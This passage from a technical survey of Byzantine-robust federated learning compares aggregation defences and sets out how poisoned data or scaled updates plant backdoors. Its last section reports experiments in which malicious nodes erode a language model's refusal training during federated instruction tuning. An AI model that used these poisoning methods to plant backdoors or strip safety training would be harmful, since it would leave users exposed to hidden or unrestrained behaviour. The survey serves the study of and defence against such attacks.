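Known rules fall short of this theoretical limit. Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a robust rule converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum if $\kappa B^2 < 1$, where $\kappa$ is the rule's robustness coefficient. With 10 Byzantine nodes among 100, the proven $\kappa$ of the trimmed mean is 0.84, so the guarantee covers values of $B^2$ up to about 1.2, compared with 8 for an ideal rule.

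They also tested the breakdown point in practice by training a simple digit classifier with ten honest nodes that each held images of a single digit. They added between one and nine Byzantine nodes, which reversed the direction of their updates. The trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and Krum all failed to converge once more than a quarter of the nodes were Byzantine, even though each was combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, which makes updates more alike.

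More data can reduce $B$. Toso and colleagues derived gradient heterogeneity in regression from the data instead of assuming a value for it. For linear regression with standardised inputs, the quantity corresponding to $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of fresh examples each node uses per round. With large enough batches, $\kappa B^2 < 1$ holds, and the guarantee again covers any Byzantine minority for which the aggregation rule's $\kappa$ stays bounded. But if the nodes' data follow different rules, larger batches do not remove the resulting error.

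### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Robust rules work best when honest updates are similar, so a server can mix the updates before applying the rule. In *bucketing*, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, the server randomly shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies a rule such as the median to the averages.

If bucketing puts the ten nodes that report seven 0s and three 10s into random pairs, the three 10s land in different pairs in two-thirds of rounds. The pair averages are then 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0, with a median of 5. In the remaining third, two of the 10s share a pair, the pair averages are 10, 5, 0, 0 and 0, and the median is 0. Over many rounds, the result averages 3.3. If all ten nodes are honest, the correct value is 3, so this is far better than the 0 that the median returns without bucketing.

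If the three nodes are Byzantine, however, bucketing makes things worse. One Byzantine update spoils the average of its group, so three Byzantine nodes out of ten can spoil three groups out of five. In rounds where they do, sending 10 million instead of 10 makes the median 5 million. Averaging in groups of $s$ divides the variance between honest inputs by $s$, but it can also multiply the Byzantine share by $s$. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that pairing can lower a breakdown point from one half to one quarter.

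*Nearest-neighbour mixing* avoids the randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of the $N - b$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. Krum still returns a single vector, but that vector now combines information from most of the nodes. Allouah and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Fixing by Mixing*, proved that it changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

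$$\frac{8b}{N - b}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

With 2 Byzantine nodes among 100, the bound for the median falls from 4.2 to 0.84. With 10, it rises slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4, so the guarantee improves only when Byzantine nodes are rare.

In experiments, mixing helped well beyond that range. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 nodes, 4 of them Byzantine, and distributed the images very unevenly. They tried five attacks on each defence and recorded the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. The table gives each defence's result under the most damaging attack. Without Byzantine nodes, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy.

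| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

The worst attack on Krum left the model no more accurate than random guessing, which would give about 10%. Nearest-neighbour mixing was the best protection for every rule, but even the best combination lost 19 percentage points of accuracy when four nodes were Byzantine. Mixing is also about as slow as Krum.

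Neither method can distinguish unusual data from sabotage. With $b = 3$, nearest-neighbour mixing changes the three 10s to 4.3 and leaves the seven 0s unchanged, so the median is still 0.

### Honest nodes with unusual data

Robust rules can discard gradients from rare data even when nobody attacks. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues made a version of the digit dataset in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. They shuffled the images, divided them among 16 honest nodes, and had each node compute its gradient from one image at a time. In most rounds the two most common digits supplied most of the gradients, so the median, the geometric median and Krum treated the rest as outliers. The models learned only those two digits, which made up 75% of the images, so their accuracy could not exceed 75%. The trimmed mean and centred clipping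 did not have this limit.

Larger batches solve the problem if the data are shuffled, because every batch then contains several digits, but they do not help if each node holds different digits. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues tested the harder case with 20 honest nodes and rare digits. They also tested equally common digits with 25 nodes, five of which were Byzantine and sent copies of one honest node's updates. The server cannot filter out the copies without also filtering out the honest original. The attack makes one node's data count several times and the other nodes' data count for less.

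| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | Same, with bucketing | Copied updates | Same, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The plain average did at least as well as almost every robust rule in both tests. Copied updates do it little harm, but it does not limit the effect of a node that sends an extreme value such as −50 million. Bucketing recovered much of the lost accuracy, and centred clipping lost hardly any.

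Centred clipping keeps unusual nodes because it shortens their updates instead of discarding them, but a shortened malicious update still affects the average. In the earlier example, five nodes send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −50, and the clipping limit is 0.5. If the server repeatedly clips the updates around a reference point and uses their average as the next reference point, the result settles at 0.875 instead of the honest average of 1.0. Wang and colleagues proved that this bias grows with both the honest nodes' heterogeneity and the Byzantine share. In their illustration with 9 Byzantine nodes among 19, the clipped estimate moved away from the true honest average even when it started there.

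Their alternative ignores any update beyond the limit, which gives exactly 1.0 in the example. They report that it was more robust than competing rules in most of their tests on digits, clothing and small photographs. But this added protection against sabotage makes the rule less accurate when an honest node has unusual data. If the fifth node is honest and sends 2.0, the correct average is 1.2. Clipping then settles at 1.125, while the new rule ignores the fifth node and returns 1.0.

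Parsa and colleagues also noticed that after a server removes suspicious nodes, some labels may be scarce among those that remain, and weighting the remaining nodes equally does not correct this. Their method of learned weights caps each node's weight and limits how many nodes can have any weight. In a test on handwritten digits with heavily skewed data and 40% of the nodes malicious, the honest nodes' weights soon stabilised and the malicious nodes' weights stayed low. The method still looks for updates that point in a common direction, on the assumption that honest gradients form a cluster, so an honest node far outside that cluster may lose its weight too.

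Another approach is to train a partly different model for each node. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the nodes share most of a network but each keeps its own final layer. In every round, a node fits its final layer to its own data, then computes a gradient for the shared layers and sends it to the server, which applies a robust rule. If the shared layers can serve every node well, the honest gradients for those layers become similar as training proceeds. Toso and colleagues proved that the error caused by lasting differences between nodes then disappears. Hospitals with different diagnostic habits could use this method, because each needs a model that works on its own patients. The method does not suit a run meant to produce a single model for public release.

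### Errors hidden in one parameter

Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing score an update by its distance from other updates, summed over all parameters. Noise makes this distance large in a large model, even for honest updates. If each of $d$ parameters has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a typical honest update lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the honest average. A Byzantine node can match the average in every parameter except one, put an error of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ into that one, and be no farther from the average than a typical honest update. This error is 1,000 times the usual noise in a parameter for a model with a million parameters, and more than 30,000 times for a model with a billion.

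The coordinate-wise median would catch an error like that, because it is computed separately for each parameter. But it lets through a small shift in every parameter, and a million small shifts can add up to a large change in the model.

Bulyan, a rule that El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed in 2018, combines both kinds of check. *FedGraM* (2025) describes the server as applying it in two stages.

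1. It applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly. Each time, it moves the update closest to the rule's result into a selected set, until it has selected $N - 2b$ updates.
2. For each parameter separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $N - 4b$ values closest to that median.

With 11 nodes, 2 of them Byzantine, the server selects 7 updates and averages 3 values for each parameter. At most 2 of the 7 selected updates are Byzantine, so the median always lies within the range of the honest values, and an enormous error in one parameter is always filtered out.

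According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), Bulyan needs $N \ge 4b + 3$ nodes to tolerate $b$ Byzantine ones, so at most 24 of 100 nodes can be Byzantine, compared with 49 for the median. The server also discards most of the honest nodes' values. Because Bulyan uses no information from earlier rounds, small biases can still build up from round to round.

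### Robust gossip

Gossip averaging has no server to reject bad updates, so every node needs its own defence. As Allouah and colleagues point out, an honest node has one advantage over a server because it can trust its own model, while a server has no update it knows to be reliable.

ClippedGossip uses this advantage. According to *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), each node checks whether a received model lies within a set radius of its own parameters and, if not, moves it to that radius before averaging. In the earlier ring of four nodes, each node gives its own value a weight of 1/2 and each neighbour's a weight of 1/4. If one node holds 2.0 and receives 2.2 from an honest neighbour and −50 from a Byzantine one, plain averaging gives −10.95. With a radius of 0.5, the node replaces −50 with 1.5, and the average is 1.925.

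How many Byzantine nodes robust averaging can withstand depends on the shape of the network. Suppose two groups of ten nodes can communicate only through one additional node. If that node is Byzantine, it controls everything each group learns about the other. No rule can then ensure that the two groups ever agree, even though fewer than 5% of the nodes are Byzantine.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) measures the shape by the *spectral gap* $\gamma$, which is 1 if a single exchange brings all nodes to agreement and close to 0 if information spreads slowly. Its proof guarantees that honest nodes move closer together only if

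$$\delta < \frac{\gamma^2}{32}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest share of weight that Byzantine nodes have in any honest node's average.

| Network | $\gamma$ | Byzantine share must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Every node linked to every other, equal weights | 1 | 3.1% |
| Ring of 4 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Ring of 16 | 0.04 | 0.005% |

In either ring, a single Byzantine neighbour has a weight of 25%, so the guarantee does not cover even one. The factor of 32 comes from the method of proof, and real networks may well tolerate more Byzantine weight than the guarantee allows. The dependence on $\gamma$ is harder to avoid, because honest nodes that exchange information slowly also correct each other slowly.

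Choosing the radius is also a problem. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* argues that the theoretical rule for setting it requires knowing which nodes are honest. A node that knew this could ignore the Byzantine nodes and would not need to clip. The results are very sensitive to the radius, and it is unclear what happens if a node sets it too high and clips too little.

### Private data and assigned data

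These limits may be more serious for large models. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) argues that engineers will not be able to fix the security flaws of such models without reducing their accuracy. The models are most accurate when they memorise their training data, including user-generated data. A server that discards unusual updates to limit sabotage therefore also loses some of what makes the model accurate.

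This argument is strong for federated learning on private data, because phones and hospitals hold different data for legitimate reasons and the server cannot look at the data to find out why an update is unusual. The lower bounds apply in full, so an operator has to choose between excluding honest participants with unusual data and tolerating some sabotage.

Differences between honest nodes' data weaken the guarantees much less if the organiser supplies the data. In an open run over the internet, each node can train on a random share of a public dataset. The honest nodes' updates then differ mainly because of sampling noise, which momentum and larger batches reduce. Three honest nodes out of ten would hardly ever report 10 while the others report 0. Karimireddy and colleagues note that earlier work had overcome heterogeneity when the server has the entire dataset, as in volunteer computing.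 An organiser who knows which examples a node should have used can also give the same examples to a second node and compare the results.

Assigning the data to nodes does not help if the public dataset is corrupt. Honest nodes will then compute correct updates from bad examples, and these updates will agree, so aggregation rules will have nothing to reject.

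## How does poisoned data plant hidden behaviour in a shared model?

A node can follow the training procedure exactly and still corrupt the shared model if somebody has tampered with its training examples. This is called data poisoning, and it requires less access than model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the update itself. For example, a phone's owner can type misleading text without breaking into the keyboard app.

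Most of the Byzantine nodes described so far lowered the model's accuracy on all inputs, but an attacker may prefer a backdoor that works only on chosen ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 15 published attacks and found that attackers mostly use model poisoning to cause general damage and data poisoning, alone or combined with altered updates, to target particular inputs. Researchers have often tested a defence against only one of these kinds of attack.

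### Why a backdoor is hard to notice

A backdoor barely affects a model's test score, because test sets contain few or none of the inputs that trigger it. If such inputs make up one in 10,000 test examples, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

A model's behaviour on rare inputs can be separate from its behaviour on ordinary ones. Suppose a model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_2$ is 0 for every ordinary input and 1 for a few rare ones. Changing $w_2$ has no effect on any ordinary test, but it can move the output for the rare inputs to any value. Now suppose an honest node has some of these rare inputs and $w_2 = 3$ fits its data, while an attacker wants $w_2 = -3$. Both send updates that change only $w_2$. The server cannot tell which update is right without knowing what the rare inputs are and how to label them.

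In real training, poisoned updates are just as hard to tell from honest ones. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that operators use federated learning to learn from unusual data, so the server should accept local models that differ widely from the shared one. An attacker who controls a node's software can also train its model to look ordinary by whatever measure the server applies. If the operator uses secure aggregation, the server cannot inspect individual updates.

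Inspecting the finished model has limits too. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proved that if an attacker can fool a network by slightly altering its inputs, and the network has enough capacity, some small change to its parameters will produce the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs. This change leaves the network's answers on ordinary examples as they were. Ruling out backdoors is therefore at least as hard as making networks immune to altered inputs, which was an unsolved problem. Wang and colleagues also proved that checking a network for any deviation from its intended behaviour is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case, though an auditor may still find a crude backdoor.

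### Backdoors in image and word models

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested backdoors on two simulated federations. The first had 100 nodes, ten of which took part in each round, and trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. In separate tests, the attacker wanted the model to mislabel green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. Only the attacker's nodes had images with the chosen feature.

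The second federation had 83,293 nodes, each a Reddit user, and 100 of them took part in each round. The model predicted the next word, as a phone keyboard does. The attacker wanted it to finish a particular sentence with a particular word, such as a brand name.

Plain averaging dilutes a single node's contribution, and its effect on the model soon fades. The attacker therefore enlarged its update to offset the averaging, exploiting a weakness that Blanchard and colleagues had proved in linear aggregation rules. This works best late in training, when the honest updates are small and largely cancel. One malicious node using this method in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% with no loss of accuracy on the main task, whereas data poisoning by one node in one round failed.

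When the attacker controlled several nodes, model poisoning still needed far fewer of them than data poisoning. In the image test, model poisoning with 1% of the nodes worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. In the word test, model poisoning with 0.01% of the nodes, or eight users, had an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The server would pick one of those eight users about once in the whole experiment. Data poisoning needed 2.5% of the nodes, or about 2,000 users, for a similar effect.

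The image success rate came from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out images per backdoor, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat green cars in general.

### Clipping, noise and rare inputs

A greatly enlarged update is easy to limit. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested norm clipping, which caps the size of each update, against this attack. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 nodes per round, and the backdoor made the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest nodes hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits.

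Without a defence, the attack's success depended mainly on the share of nodes that were malicious, and the attack weakened when that share fell below 1%. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 therefore left most honest updates unchanged, and stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack, but adding a little random noise after clipping provided much of the missing protection. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the limit and stayed within it, but cautioned that better attacks might exist.

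The same defence worked less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and found that clipping with noise reduced the backdoor's success from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, clipping alone left three backdoors working 60% to 70% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then chose backdoors that honest nodes would be unlikely to correct. Their attacks targeted *edge cases*, inputs that a model would normally handle well but that rarely appear in the training or test data.

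| Task | Nodes (per round) | Rare inputs | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 200 (10) | Planes of Southwest Airlines | Truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| Large photographs | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated label |
| Mood of tweets | 1,948 (10) | Favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
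| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 (100) | Sentences about Athens | A disparaging word |

These backdoors worked when 0.5% to 1% of the nodes were malicious. The backdoor was weaker, though still fairly strong, when honest nodes held half of the rare examples with correct labels, and even weaker when they held 90%.

On the plane images, data poisoning got past two of the defences, norm clipping and the geometric median. Krum and MultiKrum usually rejected the poisoned updates because they were too far from the others. Model poisoning that kept its updates close to the shared model got past every defence in the test. It worked even better under Krum, which sometimes selected the malicious update and discarded all the honest ones.

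Krum blocked data poisoning, but it also excluded honest nodes. Wang and colleagues gave some of the Southwest images, correctly labelled, to ten honest nodes. Krum never selected any of the ten, and MultiKrum selected them only occasionally, when several happened to be in the same round. In another test, an honest node had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also excluded that node, and the final model was poor at recognising WOW's planes. Without Krum, the model learned to recognise the honest node's planes but also learned the backdoor.

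### How long a backdoor lasts

Backdoors usually fade after the attacker stops, because honest nodes keep training the model. In a real network, most parameters affect many inputs, so their training gradually changes the ones the backdoor relies on. In the two-parameter example, by contrast, the backdoor would last forever, because honest data with $x_2 = 0$ have no effect on $w_2$.

Backdoors with rarer triggers fade more slowly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, probably because green cars resemble pictures that honest nodes had. In their word model, 94% of the parameters belonged to individual words, and of these, a node updated only the ones for words in its own text. A backdoor that used rare words could therefore go many rounds without correction. Even one of the weaker word backdoors worked for more than 20 rounds.

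*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured persistence more systematically. In one set of tests, nodes trained a character classifier on handwriting from 3,550 people, with 30 nodes per round and 10% of all nodes malicious. The malicious nodes poisoned their data for 300 rounds, and honest training then continued for another 300. The table gives the backdoor's average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and, in brackets, the number of rounds it stayed above 50% after the attack ended. The "tailored pattern" is a trigger that the attacker adjusts to exploit weaknesses in the current shared model.

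| Rule | Fixed pattern | Rare inputs | Tailored pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65% (48) | 92% (198) | 98% (299) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 26% (0) | 89% (50) | 100% (299) |
| Trimmed mean | 86% (49) | 93% (36) | 100% (299) |
| Geometric median | 99% (156) | 97% (139) | 100% (299) |
| Krum | 0% (0) | 97% (132) | 100% (299) |
| Norm clipping | 67% (51) | 94% (184) | 98% (299) |
| Robust Learning Rate | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 74% (299) |

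The fixed-pattern backdoor was more successful under some robust aggregation rules than under plain averaging. Robust Learning Rate, which is designed to reverse the effect of malicious updates, was the best defence here, but on photographs all three backdoors reached 100% success against it at some point during the attack.

The tailored pattern's success needs to be interpreted differently from that of the other two because, on photographs, it already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began. Part of its success therefore comes from a weakness the model already had, which honest training would not remove.

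The server's step size also affects how long a backdoor lasts. A larger step lets an attacker plant a backdoor faster, but honest updates then erase it faster too. Dao and colleagues suggest a value between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. They used 0.1 for the defences that have this setting, which may explain some of the differences in the table.

A backdoor can fade with further training, but this protects users only if that training happens before they receive the model. A backdoor planted shortly before the final round stays in the released version. If a phone keyboard's model is trained indefinitely, the attacker's nodes may take part again and renew the backdoor.

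### How many nodes could an attacker control?

Dao and colleagues assumed that 10% of the nodes were malicious, and many earlier experiments assumed more. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that such percentages are unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Google, drew their own limits for the malicious share from surveys and discussions among specialists.

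| | Earlier studies of general damage | Proposed range for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in total | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Nodes in each round | All | A small fraction |
| Malicious nodes, data poisoning | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% |
| Malicious nodes, model poisoning | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% |

The limit is lower for model poisoning because the attacker has to break into each phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, which a government could easily afford. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and employ engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords.

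They then tested how much attacks within these limits lowered overall accuracy. With plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of the nodes lowered accuracy on photographs from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. On shopping records, the same attacks lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3% and 76.4% respectively. On handwriting, the paper reports a loss of 10 percentage points from model poisoning in its introduction but about 2 in its results section. With norm clipping, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, no attack within the limits lowered accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three tasks. Norm clipping needs much less computation than the other two, and they concluded that it was enough. Capping the number of examples each node may use also made data poisoning largely harmless.

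Plain averaging resisted poisoning mainly because malicious nodes rarely took part. The handwriting test had 34,000 nodes, with 50 per round. If 0.01% are malicious, one appears in about one round in 200, or two or three times in the 500-round run. Larger rounds weaken this protection. With 5,000 phones per round, the upper end of what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, and the same malicious share, about 39% of rounds would include a malicious phone.

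Their measure also favours plain averaging, because they scored each run by its highest accuracy in any round, so a model that an attack ruined late in training could still score well. A nine-point loss on shopping records is hard to call negligible in any case. The evidence for norm clipping is stronger, since it kept the loss of accuracy below five points even after 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of the nodes poisoning their updates.

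The argument's largest gap is that it covers only general damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors out of their experiments and acknowledge that simple data poisoning can plant one despite the best defences. The eight Reddit users in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment made up 0.01% of the nodes, within the proposed limit, but the system had no defence in place. Wang and colleagues found that less frequent attacks took longer to plant a backdoor but still succeeded if training lasted long enough.

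*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) objects to the assumption that attackers are few. Creating fake accounts is often easy, and Facebook reported removing around 6 billion of them in 2019. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a provider has fake accounts under control, and say that a provider facing millions of them should fix that before using federated learning. This is reasonable advice for a phone maker that can verify devices, but the organiser of a permissionless run cannot rely on it.

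Benchmarks published in 2025 partly support both positions. Dao and colleagues found that errors and generous assumptions had made some published attacks look stronger than they are. Most attack programs added the trigger at a stage of image processing that an attacker could not reach in practice. Correcting a related error made one attack much weaker. Another attack, which split its trigger among several malicious nodes, lost much of its effect when the server picked nodes at random instead of all the malicious ones together.

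Defences also did badly. One detection method, FLAME, looks for updates that point in unusual directions. In a test on photographs, only 4% of the updates it rejected were malicious, although malicious updates made up at least 10% of all updates in those rounds, so rejecting updates at random would have worked better. MultiKrum was right more than 80% of the time, but Dao and colleagues had given it the number of malicious nodes in each round.

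These tests made 10% of the nodes malicious, so they provide little evidence about a keyboard on a billion phones. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is also closer to a small federation, because every node takes part in every round. It covers 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and setting. The most damaging kinds of model poisoning differed between its two datasets. On digits they were mostly subtle attacks, while on photographs they included random noise and updates with their signs reversed. A defence that works well on one dataset may therefore fail on another.

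### Ten hospitals

In a consortium of ten hospitals, one bad member is 10% of the nodes. It takes part in every round, so random selection gives no protection. If the server weights hospitals by how many examples they report, the bad member can also gain influence by exaggerating its count. Dao and colleagues gave all nodes equal weight for this reason.

Norm clipping also helps less when there are few participants. One node among 5,000 can contribute at most 0.02% of the clipping limit to the average, while one hospital in ten can contribute 10% in every round. If the backdoor concerns a rare disease, the other nine hospitals may also have no examples that would correct it. A server that rejects unusual updates may exclude the only hospital that treats the disease.

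Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in such consortia, because members are bound by contracts, run professionally maintained software and risk criminal liability. They tested data poisoning with 50 institutions and found no effect, even with plain averaging. But a small share of the institutions' customers supplied the bad data, and the institutions themselves were honest, so the test does not show what happens when one member in ten is corrupt or an intruder controls its computers.

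Contracts deter sabotage only if the other members can prove who was responsible. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that an operator training on pooled data may have records of where the data came from and logs of the whole training process. In federated training, privacy protections and differences between nodes make such evidence much harder to obtain.

### Can bad data do as much as arbitrary updates?

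Every data poisoning attack is also possible as model poisoning, since an attacker who can send any update can send the one that the bad data would produce. Arbitrary updates seemed more powerful than data poisoning but harder to arrange, which, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) summarises, had suggested that the Byzantine threat was less serious than it looked. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that data poisoning can be just as powerful in some settings.

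They studied personalised learning, in which each node $k$ keeps its own model $w^k$ and all nodes also share a model $w$. Training minimises

$$\sum_k F_k(w^k) + \lambda \sum_k \lVert w - w^k \rVert^2$$

Here $F_k$ is node $k$'s loss on its own data, and the second term pulls each node's model and the shared model together. For any set of local models, the best shared model is their average. Suppose ten nodes train a single parameter, each with a great deal of data, and a value of 1 best fits the data of nine honest nodes. If 21 best fits the tenth node's data, the shared value is 3 instead of 1, even though the tenth node sent no false update.

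The general proof has three steps.

1. If a malicious node's false gradients settle down as training goes on, they end up close to one fixed gradient.
2. A node that always reported a certain false local model would send almost the same gradient.
3. If a learning method recovers a person's preferred model from enough of that person's examples, then enough examples consistent with the false model will make the node learn it.

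So if an attacker could produce a shared model with such a series of false gradients, some dataset can produce a model as close to it as the attacker likes. The theorem requires a constant learning rate and convex losses, which have no separate local optima. Linear and logistic regression, two simple and widely used methods, satisfy the condition in the third step.

Known limits on Byzantine robustness therefore apply to data poisoning too. If $b$ of $N$ nodes poison their data, no algorithm of this kind can guarantee a shared model closer to the honest average than

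$$\frac{b}{N-b}$$

times the largest distance between any two honest nodes' preferred models. This is one ninth for one hospital in ten, but only about a thousandth if 0.1% of a large number of phones are malicious.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the result on handwritten digits, using ten honest nodes with 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to read every digit as the next one up. The attack succeeded with false gradients, and a version with only 2,000 poisoned examples was also effective against the 60,000 honest ones. The gradient attack failed when they removed the square from the penalty, a change that limits how much any single node can influence the shared model.

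The theorem generally does not cover deep networks, because many different sets of parameters can fit a person's data equally well. It can still apply when the nodes train only the last layer of a network, and Farhadkhani and colleagues report a successful attack in that setting, in an experiment with photographs.

The theorem also places no limit on how much data the attacker supplies. The cap on examples per node that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose may therefore rule out the dataset an attack needs. They also point out that some updates cannot come from any data. For example, the function $\max(x, y)$ has a gradient of 0 or 1 with respect to each input, so no example can produce a gradient of 50, but an attacker who alters the update can set it to 50.

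Experiments with whole networks also show that data poisoning is weaker than sending enlarged updates when the server has no defence. In Dao and colleagues' tests on photographs, enlarged updates in a single round planted a fixed-pattern backdoor that worked 99% of the time under plain averaging, while poisoning the data for up to 300 rounds reached only 58%. Norm clipping reduced the single-round attack's success rate to 0% but left data poisoning at 49%.

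Data poisoning is also harder to prove. As Farhadkhani and colleagues observe, the attacker can hand over the whole dataset and show that the node did every calculation correctly. In tasks without an agreed right answer, such as deciding which posts count as hate speech, the attacker can also claim that the labels are sincere.

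## Can a few nodes undo a language model's safety training?

Chatbot developers usually start with a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text. They then train it on requests paired with good responses, a stage called *instruction tuning*. Some pairs match a harmful request with a refusal, which teaches the model to decline similar requests. In *federated instruction tuning*, several organisations tune a model together without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a low-rank adapter on its own pairs, and a server averages the adapters each round.

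A malicious organisation can join the training with data that pairs harmful requests with full answers. Unlike a backdoor, the resulting behaviour needs no trigger, so anyone who uses the shared model can get harmful answers from it.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

A single model can lose its refusals after fine-tuning on very little data. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, described in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples. The models lost their refusals within the first few training steps but kept their general language skills. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that accuracy on ordinary tasks stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the loss of safety.

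The training data may not look harmful. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model overfit to ten harmless questions and answers, on topics such as building a birdhouse. The attack substantially weakened the safety training of small chat models, and a filter for harmful content would probably miss the data. Some nodes may also do damage by accident. *FedDetox* (2026) deals with participants who do not know that their data contain toxic text.

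### Three malicious nodes out of ten

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) were the first to test such an attack on a shared model, in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a base model from Meta, with ten nodes, three of them malicious. Each node had 500 examples. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three nodes at random, and each took ten local steps.

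The honest nodes' examples came from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. The malicious nodes used either unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research, or harmful examples that another language model had generated. Ye and colleagues then gave the finished model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, and had a second language model judge whether each response was safe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

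| | LMSYS-Chat, public harmful data | LMSYS-Chat, generated harmful data | WildChat, public harmful data | WildChat, generated harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66% | 66% | 43% | 43% |
| Attack, plain average | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% |
| Attack, median | 24% | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 26% | 10% | 14% | 6% |
| Attack, Krum | 28% | 17% | 9% | 8% |
| Repair with existing data | 44% | 34% | 18% | 13% |
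| Repair with another model's data | 84% | 83% | 82% | 73% |
| Repair with the model's own data | 73% | 73% | 58% | 62% |

The largest fall, from 66% to 11%, is 55 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives a reduction of 70%. The models stayed about as helpful as before. On a ten-point test of general ability, the LMSYS-Chat model scored 4.19 without an attack and 4.14 or 4.19 with one. The WildChat model's score fell from 4.75 to 4.54 or 4.40.

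Even without an attack, many responses were unsafe. The base model had no safety training, so it could learn to refuse only from the honest nodes' data. The experiment shows that malicious nodes can keep a model from learning to refuse, which is a weaker result than showing that they can remove refusals it already has.

Ye and colleagues tested three robust aggregation methods and three other defences, and none raised the share of safe responses by more than about five points. Gains were up to 15 points on a cruder measure, which matches strings in the responses, but the model was still far less safe than without an attack.

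In the published 2025 version of the paper, Ye and colleagues explain the failure by comparing this attack with an older kind. If a malicious node labels cats as dogs, its training pulls against that of the honest nodes, which label them correctly. In instruction tuning, both kinds of node teach the model to answer directly and in detail, the honest ones for ordinary requests and the malicious ones for harmful requests, so their updates look alike. When Ye and colleagues compared the updates of six honest and four malicious nodes, they found no separate clusters, and Krum gave two of the honest nodes a weight of zero.

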